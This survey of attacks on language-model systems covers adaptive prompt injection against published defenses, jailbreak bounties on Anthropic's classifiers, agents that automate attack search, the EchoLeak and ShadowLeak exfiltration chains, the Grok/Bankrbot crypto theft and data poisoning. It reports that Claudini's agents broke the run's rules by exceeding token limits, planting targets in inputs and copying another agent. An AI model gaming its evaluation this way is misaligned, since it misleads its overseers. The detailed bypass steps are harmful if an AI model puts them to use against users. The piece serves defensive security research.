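| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for the fixed attack, which is close to the rerun's result but not to the adaptive attack's. PIGuard resisted best, but an agent using it completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Some of its resistance may come from blocking too much.

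The choice of model can hide a defense's weakness. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent and no defense, the fixed attack never worked, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A designer who added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and tested it only with the fixed attack would have recorded a perfect score.

### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues could compare the contest with the search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and in every scenario at least one person succeeded. But the search ran only once per scenario, while up to several hundred people tried each. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the crowd clearly beat one run of the search, but there is only weak evidence that a single expert does.

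The contest also recorded the share of all submissions that worked with and without each defense. MELON lowered that share for five of the six models tested, for example from 11.1% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. Spotlighting raised it for four of the six. Contestants worked on the same task with and without the defense, so practice may have distorted both comparisons. Still, MELON seems to have made attacks harder, even though people eventually beat it.

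### How far the twelve failures generalize

Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers generous resources, with no tight limit on computing time, to learn whether each defense could be beaten. But someone who sends a malicious email to a company's assistant will rarely see a filter's confidence score, and may not get hundreds of tries before somebody notices. The success rates are therefore close to a worst case, which makes them suitable for testing a claim that a defense is secure, but not for predicting losses.

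The figures also can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues kept each designer's own benchmark where they could. The 100% against Circuit Breakers and the 96% against MetaSecAlign, for example, were measured on different tasks. They chose the twelve defenses for variety and left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of these attacks could not succeed against such designs.

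Automated scoring also caused problems. At one point, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, which achieved nothing useful. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases, which makes the overall result more credible than if they had relied on a judge model.

### Web pages that mislead agents

Most of these tests used text. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, studied agents that look at screenshots of web pages. They copied ten real websites and added a pop-up with an ordinary request, such as signing in again. Its button led to a file download, a fake login page or a request for permissions. The destination appeared only in the page's code, so the screenshot contained nothing openly malicious.

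An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action before the defense raised an alarm. The adaptive attacker was a language model that rewrote the pop-up using a description of the defense and its responses. It had at most ten tries per page. One agent received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

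Averaged over the defenses, the adapted pages succeeded in about 92% of runs for each agent. However, most defenses had already failed against the fixed pages, which succeeded in 89% to 92% of runs with no defense at all. Averaging Zhang and colleagues' results for the fixed pages gives 78% for the screenshot agent and 81% for the other. Adaptation mattered most for the few defenses that had initially worked:

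| Defense | What the agent sees | Success of fixed pages | Success of adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshots | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshots | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard's early success was partly accidental, because nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, and plain borders in the screenshots pushed most pages below its threshold. In-Context Defense gives the agent worked examples of suspicious reasoning, which helped most when the attack resembled one of them. DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task, interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs with the agent that saw page elements.

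Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector, WARD-2B, on their own attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell to zero, but the detector now raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 76.7% for the other. A real website may also ask visitors to sign in, so the wording alone gives a detector little evidence of an attack. The test used a fixed set of attack pages, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would stop new attacks adapted to it.

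These rates probably overstate the danger to the strongest commercial agents, which are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model. But an attacker doesn't need access to the exact agent being targeted. Pages adapted to the Qwen agents had average success rates between 84% and 95% against agents built on two other open models with the same defenses.

### Filters for a few dangerous subjects

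Defenders have had their best results on a narrower problem. Anthropic tries to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its method. The developers start with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called the constitution, and use it to generate many training examples for two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the reply as the model writes it, and can cut it off.

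*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the report on this first version's successor, states that the first version required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. It also reports that attackers could get through by scattering a request among harmless material, or by having the model disguise its reply so that a filter that didn't see the prompt couldn't interpret it. Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

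The successor reads each reply together with the prompt that produced it. Doing this with a full-sized classifier increased computation by half, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight first check called a linear probe. Claude's layers already compute thousands of internal values for each token it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them. They estimate that this requires about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

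During training they average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. In use, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the final score for those exchanges is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

where each z is a raw score for harmfulness. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic tested each version by paying people to find a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most questions in a subject. Participants had eight target questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

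| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Computing cost of the filters (first version = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter combined with it | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

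Attackers worked on the last system for about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None of them got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

The saving in computation is clearly large, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 finds on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The rounds also differed in their questions and payments.

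False refusals are rare on average. The 0.05% refusal rate includes justified refusals, so at most one query in 2,000 was wrongly refused. Much of the drop from the original 0.38% came before the redesign, since Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the old system refused only 0.073% of queries. However, false refusals affect some users more than others, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Developers can reduce this problem by giving some users a less restricted model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, and the form for general use has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.

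People outside the paid program have had more success. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert testers, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the system with a small filter followed by a larger one. The British government's AI Security Institute examined systems from different developers and found weaknesses in every one, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Protection varied between models. For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute's testers needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier.

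### What the developers' own figures measure

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. Several now cite a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that an attacker given 15 attempts would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 5, the figures are 2.0% within 15 attempts and 0.2% on a single attempt, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The figures for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, were 5.5% and 0.5%.

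In the same quotation, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0%, seven points below OpenAI's own figure. The two companies probably used different selections of attacks or different settings, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% shouldn't be compared directly. Each company's comparison of its old and new models is more trustworthy.

The benchmark is also closer to a fixed test than an adaptive one. OpenAI's version consists of 1,810 attacks chosen from contests held earlier in 2026. GPT-5 Mini's results on AgentDojo suggest that a model can resist fifteen attempts from such a collection more easily than fifteen by an attacker who studies each failure.

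Repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would reach 99% by the hundredth. Apparently, attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others.

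OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that change their approach after each reply. It reports that Astra, without the filters that protect the public product, resisted them better than earlier models did, and that these attackers were quite different from those used in training. In OpenAI's automated test of indirect prompt injection, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. That result is harder to interpret, because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and used GPT-Red's evaluations for the test. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to pass the filters.

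Results for the same model can vary widely with the task. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test produced no successful injection. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat also reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and that safeguards cut this to 2.09%.

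Browser agents have improved the most. Attackers failed in all 129 scenarios against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent encounters, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for situations outside the sample.

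### Does a higher cost count as success?

Defenses vary widely in how much they slow an attacker. The median number of queries needed for a successful attack was 37 for MetaSecAlign, up from 14 for the Llama model it was built from. A program can send 37 queries in a short time, so the increase hardly matters. The one high-risk vulnerability found in Anthropic's latest filters took a person 30 hours to discover. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. They still consider filters useful for stopping careless or unskilled attackers.

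For jailbreaks about weapons, a defense that takes experts days to break is valuable, because most people who would misuse the model lack the skill or patience to break it. Every attempt also passes through the developer's servers, where staff can notice a persistent attacker and close the account. An attacker who succeeds may still get worse answers, as the GPQA results show. The protection is weaker if the attacker publishes the method, because others can then copy it without repeating the work until the developer blocks it.

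Prompt injection is less favorable to the defender. The attacker can practice on a private copy of a similar agent, then plant one page for many agents to read, and needs no account that could be closed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, and OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, a planted page that 10,000 agents visited would hijack about 20 of them.

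## Can language models find the attacks themselves?

Language models can find some attacks without a person directing each step, especially when they start from a library of known methods and a program can score every attempt. They are less reliable when they first have to work out how someone else's defense runs. GPT-4 needed Carlini's direction to break AI-Guardian in 2023, but researchers have since tested agents that work on their own.

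### Breaking published image defenses

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents 75 defenses for image classifiers to break. To find most of them, they started with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to a large preprint server in ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defense. The team then manually chose 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. The code for most of these would not run even after a few hours of work, often because it needed obsolete software. The remaining 46 papers provided 51 working implementations. The other 24 defenses came from a Google self-study course, which rewrites published defenses as simply as possible so that students can practice breaking them.

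The agent receives the defense's source code, a working version of the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return an altered copy of each image within the budget, and it may run any code, with no time limit. It can also have the paper describing the defense, although Carlini and colleagues found that this did not help and sometimes made the results worse. They count a defense as broken if its accuracy on the returned images is below half its clean accuracy.

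That rule is easy to check, but it doesn't account for what the designers claimed. A network with 86% clean accuracy would count as broken even if its designers had honestly claimed 42% robust accuracy. A well-made adversarially trained network, however, can keep more than half its accuracy against any known attack, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100%.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that follows the same order of steps as a human expert. It gets the defended network to run, makes the calculation differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and then extends this to PGD.

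| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two models scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. Scores on tidy practice problems are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do with research code.

In the March 2025 preprint, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then the best model on real defenses, got 31 of the 51 to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and PGD broke 11. Most failures therefore came before the agent had any gradient to follow. Many defenses process images in plain Python that is hard to convert into differentiable operations. Sixteen were written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. No model broke any of these,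 because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks.

Bad software caused only some of the agent's failures. When a defense masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. In one case, it tried something like BPDA but based its substitute gradient on the sum of the pixels. That gradient is nonzero but does not point in a useful direction.

Nobody seems to have published a score for a 2026 model. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, still cited the preprint's figures in April 2026. The best single agent's score rose from 21% in the preprint to 30% in the conference version four months later, and coding agents have become much better since then, so 37% is probably out of date. A higher score would need careful interpretation, because newer models may have been trained on published attacks on some of these defenses. In 2025, however, giving the agent the relevant attack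 paper did not significantly raise its success rate.

### Rewriting the attack algorithm

Attacks on open language models give an agent an easier start, because the loss scores every attempt. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, asked coding agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, to improve on GCG and its descendants. The agent does not write the adversarial text. It writes the program that searches for the text using the target model's weights. (Other researchers have used one model to talk another into misbehaving. Financial Express' *Can AI hack AI?* describes a study in which four reasoning models did this to nine targets, with an overall success rate of 97%.)

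The agent starts with the code and results of 33 earlier methods. In each round it reads the results so far, writes a new variant, runs it and inspects the loss. The variant is then added to the library, so later rounds can build on it. Every method gets the same number of arithmetic operations, which stops a variant from scoring better just by running longer. At the end, Panfilov and colleagues test the methods on targets the agent has not seen.

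One of their targets was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that checks whether a message breaks a safety policy. The attack adds 30 tokens to a harmful request so that the model skips its reasoning and labels the request safe. The agent developed its methods on a single request. On 40 new requests about weapons of mass destruction, the best methods from two separate runs of the agent succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best older method. An earlier abstract by Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% for the agent's methods and at most 10% for the older ones. The lead is about 30 points in both versions, but the success rates are much higher in the later one.

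For a second search, the researchers chose a task with no harmful content: finding 15 tokens that make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning for a method to exploit, so a lower loss has to come from better optimization. The agent worked on three small models, and the researchers then tested its methods on the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, which none of the searches had used. The attack had to make this model print "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The agent's best method succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best older method succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning.

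The algorithm, rather than the adversarial text, transfers here, and running it requires MetaSecAlign's weights. The result is therefore no evidence about commercial models whose weights are secret. The attack's goal, printing one word, is also much easier than making an agent carry out a task.

The table shows the average loss on new random targets, where lower is better. It compares the agent's method from the MetaSecAlign test with I-GCG, which had the best average among the older methods after tuning.

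| Target model | Used in the agent's search | Tuned I-GCG | Agent's method | Best older method on this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 2.24 | 0.27 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 3.16 | 4.49 | 3.05 |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 3.27 | 2.33 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 1.86 | 1.41 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 2.01 | 0.77 | 2.01 |

The agent's method has the lowest average, but it loses clearly on Llama-2-7B, even though the agent spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, ADC, an untuned method from 2024, does far better. The comparison also puts some older methods at a disadvantage, because Panfilov and colleagues removed their jailbreak-specific parts and the tuning program used only Qwen.

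### How much of this is new?

Most of the agent's work recombines known parts. Its method in the table is built on ADC, which lets each position hold a blend of many tokens, uses the gradient to adjust the blends smoothly, and gradually forces each one toward a single token. The agent added gradient rescaling inside the model, a technique from another method. It also summed the losses of the K attempts run at once instead of averaging them, because averaging divides each attempt's gradient by K. It then tried dozens of variants that differed only in their numerical settings.

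Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The closest were ways of escaping dead ends, such as replacing some tokens at random once an attempt stops improving, but similar techniques have long been used in general optimization. The agents also relied heavily on the library. With all 33 methods, Opus 4.6 reached a training loss of 0.12 on Qwen, compared with 2.12 when it had only GCG and internet access. For GPT-5.5, the losses were 1.06 and 6.03.

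Some of the apparent progress came from cheating. Late in one run, the agent began using more tokens than the rules allowed and starting each search from the previous best answer. Its training loss fell sharply, but its results on new requests did not improve. GPT-5.5 found a way to place the random target in the starting input. In another run, it copied from a Claude agent working on the same machines, and the researchers stopped that run and rewound it to an earlier point. The researchers also decided when to move the agent to a new target model, so the search was not fully automatic.

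Recombining known techniques can still make attacks much more successful. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent improve a program that writes jailbreak prompts, without access to the target's weights. When the agent could change only numerical settings, about 46% of attempts on GPT-4.1 succeeded in the later rounds. Allowing it to add prompt templates raised this to 64%, and allowing it to rewrite the program freely raised it to 79%. The eight techniques it invented when rewriting freely each combined two or more of the nine it started with. This lack of novelty shouldn't reassure defenders much, since known tools were also enough for Tramèr and colleagues.

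Newer models may contribute more ideas of their own. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. This is Anthropic's account of its own model, and cryptography is only a neighboring field, but the flaws were in the mathematics of the algorithms rather than in code that implements them.

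### Cheaper attacks and earlier repairs

These searches take little money or computation. In the 2025 preprint, an attempt on one image defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74. Gautam and colleagues produced two sets of 200 jailbreak prompts in about 15 hours for $116. In *Claudini*, each search for random tokens took 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which a top-end processor can do in a few minutes.

They also require less skill from the user. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an operator at Dreadnode, a security company, who stated goals in ordinary language while an agent chose and ran the attacks. The agent ran 674 attacks against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, and 85% succeeded. Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025, so this rate doesn't show how well the attacks would work on the strongest systems. The labor savings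 apply more broadly, because a coding agent can build the tools, which by one account is most of the effort in a real attack.

Dreadnode's researcher told Help Net Security that agents sometimes refuse to help, even with legitimate tests. These refusals do little to stop an attacker who can choose the agent. In *Claudini*, Kimi K2.6, whose weights are public, did about as well as Opus 4.6.

Defenders can run the same searches before release and use what they find for repairs. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, built a loop that must write down why an attack should work, and what would disprove that explanation, before trying it. The targets were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running on three other companies' models. With one attempt per new case, the resulting attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method. Part of that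 gap may come from the models doing the research, because the loop ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 while the rivals developed their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. The rivals also look weak because even the best of them did worse than the attacks already published with the three benchmarks, which averaged about 37%.

Mao and colleagues used the explanations to write patches that removed the conditions each attack depended on. Attack success on one benchmark fell by 41 points, about 14 more than with the best general defense. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents devise the training that reduces jailbreaks and other failures. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents were optimizing for public benchmarks, and a jailbreak defense that does well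 on those may still fail against attacks adapted to it.

### A minimum test for new defenses

Panfilov and colleagues propose that every new defense should survive an automated search like theirs, and that claims for a defense that fails are not credible. AutoAttack plays a similar role for image classifiers, but its attacks are fixed. An agent can change strategy by rewriting its attack, so it might overcome Tramèr and colleagues' objection to automating adaptive attacks.

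*Claudini* only partly demonstrates that language models can find attacks themselves. The researchers gave the agent a fixed loss to lower, and neither target had a separate detector or a hidden check. For many image-classifier defenses, the hard part of the attack was realizing that the standard loss was the wrong thing to optimize. *AutoAdvExBench* does test this skill, and its agents failed on most of the real defenses.

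A search that breaks a defense shows that the defense is vulnerable, but a search that fails may simply have been weak. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates adapted prompt injections automatically, got past four of the five defenses that had almost completely stopped fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini. When *APEX* (2026), which presents a newer defense, tried the same tool on an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the tool did little better than the original attacks. The paper left out this result, which could have been reported as a pass, because the attacks put so little pressure on the defense.

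Different attackers also find different weaknesses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) used three language models to attack the same agents. Together, the models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best one alone, but they also made three times as many attempts. People find further weaknesses, as the contest run by Nasr and colleagues showed.

A defense that passes a test with one model may still fail against a later one. Opus 4 broke several real defenses that Sonnet 3.5 did not. A report that a defense passed therefore needs to name the agent, its computing budget and the methods it started from. The designer should also run the same search on a similar defense that others have already broken, because if the agent can't break that one, its failure on the new one means little. Attackers can repeat the search whenever a stronger model comes out, so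 the designer has to repeat the test for as long as the defense is in use.

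## Which attacks on deployed language-model systems cause real harm?

Indirect prompt injection has the clearest link to real losses, although few such losses have been reported. In May 2026 a thief took about $200,000 in cryptocurrency by getting one chatbot to write a payment order that another program carried out. Researchers have shown that outsiders could poison training data, extract memorized text from a model, and copy part of a model through its public interface. These attacks cost between about $20 and $2,000, but the evidence for them comes from researchers' tests, not from known victims.

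### From planted text to a harmful action

An application built on a language model usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved material into one prompt, which the model processes as a single sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks where the instructions end and the retrieved material begins, so an attacker who can get text into the material can try to give the model instructions. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the model directly.

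Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the 2023 demonstration used hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its system's rules.

An attacker may need little access to a system. In a security company's test for the online bank bunq, described in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), researchers sent a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description and passed it to the model. The bank's own app could then show the customer a personalized phishing message.

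If the application can also send data or money, an injection can cause a loss before the user has read anything.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented product flaw of this kind is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) presents the findings of Aim Labs, the research team that discovered the flaw. An attacker needed no account at the victim's company and only had to send an employee an email.

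Reddy and Gujral explain how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards one after another. A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at Copilot, so the attack used an email worded as a request to its human reader. The email also included an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer didn't reveal its role.

When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The planted instructions made the model put sensitive details from those documents into a web address on the attacker's server. Opening that address sends the details to the attacker.

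Copilot's filter removed ordinary outside links from its answers. It missed links that put the address on a separate line and refer to it from the text, which Markdown, the formatting language Copilot used, also allows. The employee still had to click the link. The researchers removed that step by having the model refer to an image, which a chat window loads automatically.

Copilot's window could load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch any address it was given. The window requested the image through that service, which requested it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen details. "Zero-click" here means that the employee didn't have to click on anything, but they did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email.

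Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and announced it in June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. On the standard ten-point severity scale, Microsoft rated it 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how much damage a flaw could do, and no one has reported any from EchoLeak.

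EchoLeak's basic pattern had appeared before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also began with an email and ended with private data hidden in a link, which the victim had to click. Researchers found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Writing about EchoLeak, the programmer Simon Willison said that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products.

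The same pattern appeared soon afterward in ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers might not have detected it. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no evidence of victims. Each fix blocked one way for data to leave, but the model could still treat retrieved text as instructions.

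### What people plant on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for attacks people have actually tried, rather than those that product flaws make possible. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources, which scan for servers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

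The table shows the apparent purpose of each injection. Some had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total number of injections.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or make it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
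| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these people seem to want bots to leave their sites alone. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Only 13 injections were attempts to steal anything, and nine of those targeted just the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such prompts work by asking 13 models to summarize pages that contained them. The models complied in at most 8% of trials, with the highest rate among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These figures are for crude prompts, few of which were tuned to a particular model. In the AgentDojo tests described earlier, adaptive attacks on undefended agents succeeded far more often.

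Google scanned several versions of the same public archive and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could have started from a very small number. The attempts at data theft were few and simple, and one was clearly a website owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Neither scan covered private email, where an attack like EchoLeak would take place, and Google's archive leaves out most social media. A phrase search also misses an injection written to sound like an ordinary office request.

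Criminals have begun trying to make money with this method. In *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden text claiming that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. The scammer apparently hoped the text would get the page past an AI system that reviews ads. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad checker.

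Another campaign targeted coding agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a Python library, which search engines ranked highly because the attacker had filled it with keywords. Hidden text contained instructions for visiting agents to fix an error by buying a $3 license. Zscaler, also a security company, built a payment agent with no spending limit and tested it in a sandbox with 26 models, four of which paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, so no payment by a real agent is confirmed. A Zscaler researcher quoted in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* suspects that the attacker kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

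Proofpoint found tools for such attacks advertised on criminal forums and calls them experimental. Cybersecurity Dive gives the price as $150 a month. The advertisements don't show that the tools work. These companies also sell protection against prompt injection, so their descriptions of individual pages are more useful than their general warnings.

### Money taken through chatbots

The clearest reported theft involved Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on X, and Bankrbot, a program that carries out cryptocurrency trades on request. Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, the thief posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the result, which was an order for Bankrbot to transfer money.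 Bankrbot then sent three billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB to the thief's wallet.

Grok only translated a message, a normal task for a chatbot. The money was lost because Bankrbot treated text from Grok's account as an order from the wallet's owner. Bankr had once blocked orders in Grok's replies for this reason, but the block was missing from the latest version. The company restored it after the theft. Its developer said that 80% of the money had been returned, which leaves about $40,000 still missing.

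Later that month Bankr lost at least $170,000 from 14 wallets and promised to repay its users in full. The loss is well supported, but its cause is uncertain. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* attributes the loss to another injection through Grok. It cites a security specialist whose explanation relied on a reply posted by Bankrbot itself, and chatbots are unreliable sources on their own failures.

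Two incidents at one small company can't show how common such thefts are. A company whose assistant leaks a document may never find out, and may keep quiet if it does. Cryptocurrency thefts are more likely to become known because anyone can see the transfers.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also plant material in a model's training data before the model is trained. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this. In one, the attacker targets a large image dataset. These datasets often consist of a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains on the list expire, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterward gets the new picture with the old caption.

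The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. Their other method targeted Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its articles on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot can end up in the training data even if a volunteer removes it minutes later.

How much poisoned data an attacker needs depends on the goal. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They aimed to plant a simple backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model learned to write gibberish after the trigger.

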